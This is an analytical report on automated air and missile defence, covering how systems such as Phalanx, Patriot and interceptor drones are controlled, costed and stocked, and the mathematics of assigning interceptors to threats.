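# Arms Races and the Design of Automated Defence

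## What is an automated defence, and where does its objective come from?

An automated defence is a system that does some or all of the work of detecting, classifying, ranking and engaging incoming weapons without a human doing each step. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the operating principle has stayed the same since then. A radar finds and follows objects, and a computer works out which of them to shoot at. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with such systems. The systems protect ships, bases, cities and borders against missiles, rockets, aircraft and one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves by flying into their targets.

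Each of these systems has an objective, which is whatever people have built or tuned it to achieve. Sometimes the objective is a formula, but more often nobody has written it down, and an observer has to infer it from the settings, the tests and the purchase criteria. In either case, an attacker who watches how the defence behaves and changes what he sends makes the objective harder to achieve.

### One drone, from detection to assessment

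Take a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran, on its way to a power station. Three very different weapons show how a defence might deal with a threat of this kind. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last line of defence. The Patriot is an American long-range missile battery. The third is an interceptor drone, a small aircraft that a Ukrainian crew steers into the intruder. (An interceptor is any missile, drone or projectile that a defender fires to destroy an incoming weapon.)

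A radar first detects the target by sending out radio signals and registering the echoes. The U.S. Navy describes the Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs the entire chain by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed. More people take part in Ukraine, where a radar team spots the Shahed and an interceptor crew launches its drone (Moskalenko, 2026, *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*).

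A computer then joins successive echoes into a track, which is an object the sensors are following, whether or not anyone has identified it. People do very little of this work and could not do it at scale. Russia's S-400 can reportedly follow more than 300 targets at once.

The three weapons classify threats differently. Air defences generally recognise a threat by its trajectory and velocity. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path hits the defended point, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for that point within a range of speeds, whose limits the crew can adjust by hand. None of these checks identifies the object. Missile defences often add an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe, to which friendly aircraft reply. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but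 the lack of one does not prove that it is hostile. Operators also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the system has zones in which it can safely fire. According to *Last line of defense*, a description by the manufacturer, RTX, the newer Phalanx has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

In a Patriot battery, the radar classifies the object, while people supply outside information and judge whether it is hostile. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes this division of labour in *Patriot Wars*. The interceptor drone depends most on a person. Radar can guide it to the right area, but the operator still has to find the Shahed through the drone's camera, which is much harder in fog or low cloud.

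When several dozen drones are in the air, the defence needs an order of priority. Automatic systems rank targets by criteria that people set beforehand. A ship's close-in gun generally fires first at whatever threatens the ship soonest. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and assesses whether that spot is worth defending. With interceptor drones, people seem to do most of the ranking, since each operator chases one Shahed at a time.

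The engagement rule determines whether to fire, wait or let a track pass, based on what is known about it. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot holds its fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight. Because little is public, SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally fire without waiting for approval. The drone operator approaches the Shahed from behind, then rams it with the drone or detonates the drone nearby. Speed explains much of the difference in operator control. Britain's Rapier missile system, for example, takes six seconds from detection to launch.

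The last step is assessment, which the Phalanx does itself. A drone operator's hit usually knocks off a wing or an engine, but if it does not, somebody has to judge whether there is enough time and ammunition for another attempt. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), a mathematical study, builds its model around this step, with a commander who fires a round, learns which threats survived and only then allocates the next round. A weapon that gets past every attempt is called a leaker.

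### In, on and out of the loop

This division of labour is usually described by whether the human is in, on or out of "the loop". The American definitions are based on a Defense Department directive, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected; in air defence, a person approves each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once somebody has activated it. States have not agreed on an international definition.

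One machine can move between these categories. A switch changes the Patriot from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. The US Navy's Aegis combat system also has a fully automatic mode, which SIPRI says is for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Adding AI does not by itself change a weapon's category. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that computer vision and similar functions speed up particular tasks, such as navigation or target identification, without making the whole weapon autonomous by default.

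All air defence systems are supposed to run under the supervision of a human commander, who activates them and can stop them. The effectiveness of that supervision depends on what the commander can still influence. Hawley found that the Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators could affect the engagement logic. He also came to see an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

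### Four places where an objective enters

The American military decides what a site such as a power station is worth by drawing up a Critical Asset List and a Defended Asset List. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, owns the lists, and under U.S. Air Force doctrine the area air defence commander uses them to assign Patriot batteries and other theatre-level defences. The choices are also political, since a host government may make the protection of a city or a religious site a condition for admitting foreign forces. In AFA's *Defending Forward Bases Transcript* (2023), the record of an air force association's panel, Lieutenant General Scott Pleus spoke of a "natural tension" between the South Korean government and American interests when the two set their list. Hudson Institute's *Accept Risk and Reframe Air and Missile Defense as an Enabler* argues that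 planners must accept that even command centres and fuel farms may go without full protection, because launchers are limited.

Thresholds for firing carry values too, usually without anyone stating them. Suppose a track is hostile with probability *p*. Letting a hostile one through does damage *D*, and shooting down something harmless does damage *W*. If every shot hits and interceptors are free, firing is the better choice when

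*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

A crew that waits for 90 per cent certainty is acting as though a wrongful shot were nine times as bad as letting a threat through. At 50 per cent, the two errors count equally. Real thresholds involve speed, heading and position as well as probability, but they reflect the same kind of trade-off.

These values can also come from borrowed software. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement algorithms came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to counter the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where tolerance for risk was very high. Patriot operates lower, in cluttered airspace where mistaken identity is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use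 the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the early 1990s because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for direct human participation.

A learned policy gets its objective in a more explicit way, from a reward. This is a number that the training program returns after each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total as high as possible. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained such a policy in simulation to pick targets for four weapons facing 50 drones. The reward is zero as long as no drone hits a protected zone. Otherwise it is

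*R* = −Σ (explosive power of the drone × value of the zone it hits),

summed over the drones that get through, with three zones worth 2, 5 and 10. Palmas also wrote a conventional rule for comparison, which scores explosive power from 1 to 3. On that scale a large charge on the cheapest zone costs 6 and a small charge on the dearest costs 10, so other things being equal the policy should learn to stop the small one. The three zone values are a defended asset list in miniature, and Palmas chose them.

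Over 500 simulated attacks, damage was 40.7 per cent of the maximum possible under the learned policy and 52.1 per cent under the hand-written rule. The improvement is substantial, but the simulated space was only 200 metres across, and the drones flew precomputed paths and never reacted to the defence.

Even when a defence's objective is a formula, someone has to choose the formula. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* compares three goals for the same allocation problem: clearing all threats in the shortest expected time, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and making the most effective assignments before a deadline. When all threats are equally hard to stop, spreading fire evenly is optimal for all three goals. For threats of unequal difficulty, the study develops a separate rule for each goal, so an attacker can make the defender's choice of goal matter by sending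 a mixed salvo.

Most fielded defences follow programmed rules, and learned engagement policies were still mainly a research subject in 2026. Palmas describes rule-based rankings such as "closest first" as common in real systems, offers his own policy as advice to human operators, and leaves live trials to future work. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), also research, applies a large language model to weapon-target assignment, the mathematical problem of allocating a limited number of weapons among targets. In Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (August 2025), Lieutenant General Gainey, a US Army air-defence commander, still described AI-enabled drone and missile defences as a future development. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by ARI, an advocacy group that favours certifying military AI, lists American defences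 that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. Its examples are Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, all decades old. Some weapons in service use machine learning for narrower tasks, such as recognising a target. Militaries disclose little about their engagement software, so there may be exceptions that aren't public.

Buyers and testers also set objectives. In April 2024 Brave1, Ukraine's state defence-technology cluster, opened a competition for interceptor drones. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026), entries had to intercept targets flying at up to 150 km/h and up to 1,500 metres, connect to detection systems, and be suitable for mass production. By Moskalenko's figures, the older Shahed flew at up to 200 km/h and the jet-powered version exceeds 800 km/h, so a design that only just met the criteria could not have intercepted either at top speed.

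Once a defence is in service, it is publicly judged by the share of drones it stops. Moskalenko reports that Ukraine had raised that share to 90–95 per cent for the older Shaheds, but Katola (2026) reports in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* that a third of the jet-powered ones evaded interception in October 2026. A plain interception rate counts every drone equally, wherever it was heading, so maximising it is a different goal from the one in Palmas's reward. For air bases, Hudson Institute suggests another measure, the number of sorties that a defence makes possible. By that measure, the next dollar might do more good if spent on runway repair than on a new Patriot battery.

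### What counts as an arms race

Moskalenko calls the contest between Shaheds and interceptors a "constant arms race". Scholars of war often use the term more narrowly. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as requiring "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". Scharre (2021) quotes this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and uses it to deny that military competition in AI is an arms race. The definition also requires that the growth come from the rivalry and not from domestic causes, and that the rivals have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent and sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

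To test whether such races lead to war, Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, multiplied the two rivals' smoothed growth rates. The product is high only when both are arming fast. For example, 12 per cent on each side gives 144, while 20 per cent on one side and 3 on the other gives 60. When a dispute between major powers followed an arms race, it escalated to war in 23 of 28 cases, compared with 3 of 71 when it did not. These figures need some caution because, as Sample (1997) notes in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, critics found fault with both the index and the choice of disputes.

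Spending is also a poor guide to changes in technology, so Green, in *Economics of the Arms Race*, defines an arms race as an upward adjustment in military stock and personnel that can be qualitative as well as quantitative. Biologists speak of an arms race when, for example, predator and prey keep adapting to each other's adaptations. Scharre traces this usage to a 1979 paper by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs.

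From here on, "arms race" is used in this looser sense, in which each side changes what it builds or does in response to the other. Wallace's sense would miss much of what happens to an automated defence. For example, when a gun crew resets their gun's speed limits because the enemy has begun to send slower drones, they are responding to the enemy, but the change won't appear in any defence budget.

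## How do cheap weapons change the cost of defence?

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends to send it. Suppose an attacker launches 100 one-way attack drones that cost $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in total. If the defender fires one $4 million Patriot missile at each drone, and every missile hits, the defence costs $400 million and the ratio is about 114 to 1.

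Interceptors sometimes miss, so the figure to use is the cost per kill. If each interceptor costs *c* and destroys its target with probability *k*, the defender needs 1/*k* shots per kill on average. With an attacking weapon that costs *a*, the ratio is

(*c* / *k*) / *a*.

A $5,000 interceptor drone that succeeds 60 per cent of the time costs about $8,300 per kill. Against a $35,000 drone, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is about 0.24:1, so the attacker spends about four times as much as the defender. This calculation assumes that the defender can see whether one shot has missed before firing the next. If the defender has no time to check and fires two Patriots at every drone, the cost ratio for Patriots rises from 114:1 to 229:1.

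Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,100 to $2,500, and bringing down one Shahed with Stings costs about $6,300, according to Khan's *Attrition's new rule* (2026). That would buy three of the cheapest Stings, but the maker, Wild Hornets, claims a success rate above 70 per cent, which would mean an average of fewer than one and a half per kill. Crews may be sending several at once, or the claimed rate may be too high. The cost ratio favours Ukraine either way, but it excludes the cost of radars and personnel. An analyst quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* says Ukraine does not have enough trained pilots for the fastest interceptor drones.

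### What the weapons cost

The cost of an attacking drone is uncertain. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists estimates of $20,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed, all from early in the war in Ukraine. The paper uses $35,000 because Russia has since simplified the drone and begun to mass-produce it. Across the full range of estimates, a $4 million missile costs between 50 and 200 times as much as the drone.

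Reported prices for the Patriot's current interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, also differ. CSIS uses a little over $3 million, and Small Wars Journal lists $3.9 million. Army Recognition reports that the US Army's 2027 budget requested $12.2 billion for 2,798 of them, or about $4.4 million each. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine is running low on missiles for Patriot systems* reports a proposed sale of 500 for Ukraine at $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each.

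Prices also depend on how steadily a government buys. One version of the SM-3, a missile that warships fire at ballistic missiles, rose in price from around $9 million in the 2021 budget to nearly $24 million in a 2024 supplement. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* attributes the rise to uncertainty about future orders. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* (Shiffer, 2024) gives rounded prices for other naval missiles.

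The cost of gunfire is harder to estimate. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* discusses a Phalanx gun that shot down a cruise missile in the Red Sea, but concludes only that the gun's rounds probably cost less than the missile.

| Weapon | Price each | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed or Geran attack drone | $20,000–80,000 | Analysts' estimates, in CSIS |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,100–2,500 | Press figure, in Khan |
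| APKWS laser-guided rocket | About $35,000 | US Air Force chief of staff, in Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Tamir, Iron Dome's interceptor | $40,000–80,000 | Press figure, in Khan |
| AIM-9 short-range missile | $500,000 to just over $1 million | Air Force chief of staff, in Inside Unmanned Systems; higher figure in CSIS |
| SM-2 naval missile | About $2 million | Shiffer |
| SM-6 naval missile | $3.9 million or more | Shiffer |
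| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | About $4.4 million | 2027 budget request, in Army Recognition, divided by quantity |
| SM-3 Block IB | $9–24 million | Budget documents, in CSIS |
| THAAD interceptor | About $15 million | 2026 budget estimate, in CSIS |
| Phalanx gunfire | Probably less than a cruise missile | Judgement without a figure, in CSIS |
| LOCUST X3 laser | Under $5 a shot, without the laser itself | Maker's claim, in Inside Unmanned Systems |

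THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is an American system that hits ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. The APKWS is the cheapest missile in the table that a fighter aircraft can fire at a drone. It costs $35,000, roughly the same as the drone.

### What it costs to get one drone through

The attacker pays for the drones that fail as well as those that arrive. CSIS calculated what Russia paid per target struck. It could not calculate a cost-exchange ratio for Ukraine, because the data were not detailed enough and Ukraine has many ways of stopping a drone, including cheap ones such as heavy machine guns and false satellite-navigation signals.

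They worked with a team at the University of Texas, using records that Petro Ivaniuk had compiled from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts. The records cover more than 14,700 one-way attack drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. Around 90 per cent of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets, whether because Ukraine intercepted them or for other reasons. Russia therefore had to launch ten for each one that arrived, at a cost of $350,000. If the defence stops a share *s* of the drones, the general formula is

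*a* / (1 − *s*).

When *s*, the share of drones stopped, is already high, small changes in it have a large effect on what the attacker spends for each drone that gets through. If a drone costs $35,000, the attacker spends $175,000 per arrival when the defence stops 80 per cent and $700,000 when it stops 95 per cent. Raising *s* from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the cost per arrival, as would doubling the price of the drone.

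A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones stops nine for each one that gets through. Stopping those nine would cost about $75,000 with the $5,000 interceptor drone from the earlier example, or $36 million with Patriots, assuming none miss.

Even at $350,000 per target struck, the Shahed was Russia's cheapest way to hit a target. The most cost-effective missile, possibly the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target struck. But a Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds of payload and a Shahed about 110, so each pound delivered cost roughly $450 by missile and $3,200 by drone. The Shahed is therefore cheaper only against targets that a small warhead can damage.

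The estimate relies on data from only one side in the war. The data end in December 2024 and do not separate Shaheds from the cheaper decoys that Russia sends with them. If many of the drones that failed were decoys, Russia paid less than $350,000 per hit. If a Shahed costs $80,000, Russia paid more than twice that amount. The calculation also leaves out the value of drones that fail but still tire out crews, clutter radar screens or open a gap for a missile.

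### Comparing the shot with the damage

The cost-exchange ratio is of little use to a ship's captain under attack. CSIS points out that cheap short-range missiles can protect the ship that fires them but not the merchant vessels around it, so escorts in the Red Sea needed longer-range missiles. A ship also has to fight with whatever it loaded in port. Since running out of advanced missiles could be catastrophic, commanders load for the worst threat they expect, and the crew may then have to fire an expensive missile at a cheap drone because the launcher holds nothing else. When the destroyer USS Gravely, worth roughly $2 billion, used its Phalanx gun, the incoming missile got within a mile of the ship.

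Critics of the cost-exchange ratio want to compare the cost of an interceptor with the loss it prevents. Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, compares a $4 million Patriot missile with a $2.5 billion destroyer. He agrees that firing Patriots at $500 drones is unsustainable and wants cheaper weapons for that job, but he worries mainly about ballistic missiles, against which he sees no cheap defence. Iran fired 200 of them at Israel in one night in October 2024. Mitchell reckons that if a tenth had reached Israeli cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there. He also argues that the ratio ignores deterrence, since enemy bombers stay away from bases that have Patriots.

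Shiffer, a US Navy commander, applies the same reasoning to the Red Sea. On 9 January 2024, American and British forces spent about $17 million stopping 24 missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Later that month the Houthis set fire to the *Marlin Luanda*, a tanker that would have cost $60 million to replace and was carrying $60 million of cargo. Shiffer gives the ratio of the $17 million to the combined value of the ship and cargo as 1 to 9.4, but it is about 1 to 7. He also compares the $17 million with a €5 billion oil-spill clean-up and with the $10 billion that closing the route for a day might cost the world economy.

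These larger comparisons are much weaker. They favour the defence only if that day's missiles prevented a spill or a closure. Shiffer himself reports that more than 55 per cent of shipping had diverted around Africa despite the defence.

The damage to compare with the price of a shot is the expected damage, which is usually far less than the worst case. Suppose that a weapon will hit with probability *h* if nobody shoots at it, and that a hit does damage *D*. The expected damage is *L* = *hD*. An interceptor with kill probability *k* reduces this to (1 − *k*)*L*, so on average it prevents *kL*. The shot is worth its price when

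*kL* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / *k*.

The right-hand side of the second version is again the cost per kill. The attacker's price *a* does not appear on either side, so firing a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone can be sensible. With a 90 per cent kill probability, the shot is worthwhile if the expected damage exceeds about $4.4 million. A drone heading for a power station may well meet that condition, unlike one heading for an empty field.

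A shot that is worth its price may still be the wrong shot. If the expected damage is $10 million, this Patriot yields a net saving of $5 million (0.9 × $10 million − $4 million). A $5,000 interceptor drone with a 60 per cent kill probability yields almost $6 million. The Patriot does better only when the expected damage is above about $13.3 million, because only then is its greater reliability worth the extra money. If there is time to send up to three interceptor drones one after another, their combined kill probability is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, for at most $15,000. The Patriot then has no advantage left. (These kill probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation treats each attempt as independent.)

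The price of the attacker's weapons matters once a campaign lasts for months, because it determines how many a given budget will buy. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to stop every weapon, divided by the amount the attacker spent on them. A rich defender can afford a high ratio if the attacker is poor enough. Israel has kept Iron Dome running even though, by Khan's figures, each Tamir interceptor costs at least 27 times as much as the Qassam rockets it was built to stop. At 114 to 1, however, the defender would have to spend $114 billion to stop $1 billion worth of drones.

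### Why stocks can run out before money

That $1 billion would buy about 28,600 drones, and no factory could produce as many Patriot missiles. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts production of the PAC-3 MSE Patriot missile at around 650 a year, half for the United States and half for its allies. Stopping 100 drones with one missile each would use eight weeks of that output. According to Khan, Iran makes about 500 Shaheds a month, roughly nine for every Patriot missile produced.

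More money raises production only slowly, and CSIS says the problem today is time rather than money. After Congress appropriates funds, the Pentagon needs several months to negotiate a contract. The first missile may then take another three years, and the rest of the order arrives over the following months. CSIS expects the Patriots in the 2027 budget request to start arriving in May 2029. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, intends to raise Patriot output to 2,000 a year and THAAD output from 96 a year to 400. But the Pentagon wants to go from buying 357 Patriot missiles in one budget year to buying 3,203 in the next, and Shephard Media expects manufacturing limits to hinder that increase (*Pentagon's 800% PAC-3 MSE surge faces production bottleneck as Patriot demand soars*).

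Lack of money had contributed to the munitions shortage earlier. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that planners often cut munitions to pay for ships and aircraft, which serve visibly for 30 years, while a missile sits in a bunker until there is a war or it expires. Army Recognition reports that in April 2025 the US Army raised its purchase goal for the PAC-3 MSE missile from 3,376 to 13,773. At that year's delivery rate of 214 missiles, the additional missiles alone would have taken almost 50 years to deliver. According to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*, the Army's chief of staff warned in December 2025 that stocks would stay strategically low until 2030.

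When the defender cannot replace an interceptor in time, its purchase price understates the cost of firing it. The *c* in the test above should then be the interceptor's shadow price, the damage one more interceptor would prevent.

### Interceptor stocks in the 2025 and 2026 wars

The United States does not publish its interceptor stocks, so most figures come from press reports or estimates. For the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, CSIS compared press reports with the delivery schedules in official budget documents. Iran reportedly fired around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. American forces reportedly fired about 80 SM-3s and more than 150 THAAD interceptors, though some THAAD estimates are as low as about 100.

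The budget documents show that the US had received 534 THAAD interceptors, not counting 50 bought with research money, and that none had arrived since July 2023. Its eight batteries hold 48 each, or 384 in total, which leaves 150 spares. If two batteries fired 150 interceptors between them, they used their own 96 and 54 of the spares. Reloading both would take the remaining 96 spares and leave no reserve.

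The second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told Congress in May that the US and its partners had intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. The Defense Department has not published how many interceptors this took, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026).

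Official sources have given conflicting descriptions of the remaining stock. In March the department called its Patriot stock "extremely strong", according to an earlier version of the same Congressional Research Service paper. Its inspector general later reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", citing the department's own acquisition office. In September the Congressional Budget Office estimated from public reporting that the US had probably used between half and two-thirds of its stock of certain interceptors. It estimated that replacing them would cost $13.1 billion and, for some types, take five years or more even with faster production.

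More detailed figures are available, but they are unofficial. An August news article, citing American officials, said that about 1,700 Patriot missiles, 200 THAAD missiles and 150 missiles from the Standard family, which includes the SM-3, had been used. CSIS estimated in July that 759 to 827 Patriots remained, about a third of the pre-war stock, and 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

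Other reports give different figures. Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) puts the share of THAAD missiles used at about twice what the CSIS range implies. Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet, relayed a *New York Times* report that the US had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left. If the number left was close to 1,700, either the pre-war stock was much larger than CSIS estimated or the count included older types of Patriot missile. CSIS's figures are probably more reliable, since people familiar with classified data told ABC17 News that CSIS's April estimates closely matched that data.

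These numbers do not show how many shots each kill took, because Cooper's totals include targets that partners destroyed with their own interceptors, and the American stock figures don't count those interceptors.

The shortage has spread to other theatres. In August, officials described the American interceptor shortage in Europe as "beyond critical" (PBS News, *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war*, 2026). Raufoglu's *Ukraine Critically Short Of Air Defenses* reports that Ukraine stopped none of the missiles in one large Russian attack the same month. Ukraine received an average of 12 Patriot missiles a month in 2026 and says it needs about 150 (Fakti.bg). Its problem is delivery time, since Canada, Germany and Norway have agreed to pay for the 500 missiles in the proposed sale. President Zelensky warned that the first might not arrive for several years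 (Fakti.bg).

### Do lasers and microwaves change the sum?

A laser or microwave weapon uses power instead of missiles. AeroVironment claims that its LOCUST X3 laser costs $5 a shot, so the cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 drone would be about 0.00014 to 1, excluding the price of the laser itself. A hypothetical $20 million laser would have to destroy 2,400 drones before its cost per kill fell to the $8,300 cost of the interceptor drone.

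Combat experience with lasers is short and mixed. Israel's military received the Iron Beam laser on 30 December 2025 and used it against Hezbollah rockets and drones in early 2026. Khan calls it the world's first operational high-power laser defence but gives no count of what it shot down. The US Army tested 50-kilowatt lasers on Stryker armoured vehicles in the Middle East, and media reports called the results unsatisfactory, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The Army office in charge says the remaining obstacles are maintenance, manufacturing and reliability in the field.

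A laser works by heating its target, so it has to hold the beam on one spot for a while, known as the dwell time, before it can turn to the next drone. The beam weakens with distance, and fog, cloud, rain and dust weaken it further. If a laser has range *r* and needs time *t* for each target, and a wave of drones flies straight at it at speed *v*, it can deal with about

*r* / (*vt*)

of them. Suppose the range is five kilometres and each drone takes six seconds. Older Shaheds at 200 km/h need 90 seconds to cover the distance, enough time to stop 15. The jet-powered version at 800 km/h needs about 22 seconds, enough for three. If fog halves the range, the numbers fall to seven and one. Short range also means that each laser protects only a small area. On the same assumption, covering Ukraine's 1,000-kilometre front would take about 100 lasers, each responsible for ten kilometres.

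High-power microwaves disrupt a drone's electronics, and one beam can affect several drones at once, so the time needed on each target matters less. In an August 2025 trial, the Leonidas system, made by the American company Epirus, defeated 49 drones in a single engagement. In December it disabled a drone that was guided through an optical fibre and so had no radio link to jam. Bad weather weakens microwaves less than lasers, but a wide beam loses strength quickly with distance. One solution is to carry the emitter to the target. In February 2026 the manufacturer Raytheon flew a reusable version of its Coyote interceptor against several swarms and then recovered it. Press reports widely describe the payload as a microwave weapon, but Raytheon has not confirmed this.

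Ballistic missiles, which cause the worst shortages, are much harder targets. At two kilometres a second, a missile would cross the laser's five-kilometre range in two and a half seconds, less than half the time the laser needs for one drone. In July 2026, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reported no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping them. For now, lasers and microwaves can ease the shortage mainly by stopping drones that would otherwise use up those interceptors.

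## How does a defence choose which threats to engage?

An attack can contain more weapons than the defender has interceptors, and the defender then has to let some of them through. Mathematicians study this choice as the weapon-target assignment problem. The aim is to match interceptors to threats so that as little expected damage as possible remains:

minimise Σᵢ *L*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *k*ᵢⱼ)

Here *i* stands for a threat and *j* for an interceptor. *L*ᵢ is the expected damage from threat *i* if nobody shoots at it. *k*ᵢⱼ is the probability that interceptor *j* destroys threat *i*, so 1 − *k*ᵢⱼ is the probability that it misses. Π multiplies the miss probabilities of all the interceptors assigned to a threat, which gives the probability that they all miss. Σ adds the remaining expected damage across all threats. Each interceptor can be assigned to only one threat, and a threat with no interceptor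 adds its full *L*ᵢ to the total.

Multiplying the miss probabilities assumes that the misses are independent. If one faulty radar guides every interceptor, they may all miss together, so the formula overstates the value of firing several at once.

The problem dates from the early years of operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and industrial operations. Merrill Flood proposed a version at a Princeton conference in March 1957, according to *Letter to the Editor—Flood's Assignment Model for Small Kill Levels*. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, showed that linear programming, a standard method for problems without products or powers of the unknowns, would usually give a close approximation. denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), who worked at Lockheed's missile division, published a simple algorithm for a special case of Flood's model in which the value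 of each target is known.

### An example with three interceptors

Suppose three threats, A, B and C, are expected to cause 10, 4 and 1 units of damage. The defender has three identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. The first interceptor fired at A prevents 7 units of damage on average. That leaves 3 units, so a second one fired at A prevents only 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

| Threat | Expected damage | First interceptor prevents | Second prevents | Third prevents |
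|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 | 2.8 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

When the interceptors are identical, the defender can find the best plan by repeatedly taking the largest number left in the table. The three largest are 7, 2.8 and 2.1, so two interceptors go to A, one to B and none to C. The remaining damage is 0.9 from A, 1.2 from B and 1 from C, or 3.1 in total. Sending one interceptor to each threat would leave 4.5.

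A fourth interceptor would go to B, which already has one, and prevent 0.84. Only a fifth would go to C, where it would prevent 0.7. A defender may therefore leave C alone even with working interceptors on the launcher and a clear view of the threat.

### What makes the problem hard

Taking the best available shot each time can give a poor overall result when the interceptors differ. Suppose a drone and a ballistic missile each have an expected damage of 10. A Patriot would stop the drone with probability 0.9 and the missile with probability 0.8. An interceptor drone would stop the drone with probability 0.8 but could not stop the missile. The best single shot is the Patriot at the drone, which prevents 9 units of expected damage. The interceptor drone can then only take a second shot at the drone, and 10.2 units of expected damage remain. Sending the Patriot to the missile and the interceptor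 drone to the drone leaves 4.

A computer may have to compare a great many combinations to be certain of the best plan. With 20 different interceptors and 20 threats, there are about 10²⁶ ways to assign every interceptor to a threat. In 1986 S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the computing time growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

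The proof concerns the worst case and does not rule out good approximations. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) gives a method that gets as close to the optimum as the user wants in a manageable time, as long as the number of targets is fixed. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) replaces the curves in the formula with short straight segments, and solves an example with 14 targets and 65 weapons of three types in 0.185 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

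*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) calls exact methods impractical for large real-world problems and uses the best-shot-first approach instead. The system has no central computer. Each launcher calculates how much its own shot would add and sends the figure to its neighbours as a bid, and the launchers accept bids that do not conflict. The attacker has no single command post to destroy, and the launchers are harder to locate because they transmit less.

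For a single city or base, Norkin's result suggests that computing time is not the main difficulty. The kill probabilities and expected damage are estimates that an attacker can distort, for instance with decoys, and an exact solution based on wrong estimates may be a bad plan.

### Saving interceptors for the next wave

The example with three interceptors assumes that unused ones are worthless after the attack. In a longer campaign, the defence may need them for later attacks, so firing one now is justified only if it prevents more damage than the same interceptor would prevent later.

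Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an identical attack follows tomorrow, and no new interceptors arrive in between. One interceptor held back would prevent 7 units if the attack came, so on average it is worth 3.5. A second is worth 1.4 and a third 1.05. The defender can compare these numbers with the ones in the table and again take the largest first.

| Interceptors in stock | Fired today | Held back | Shadow price | Expected damage that justifies a first shot | Threats let through |
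|---|---|---|---|---|---|
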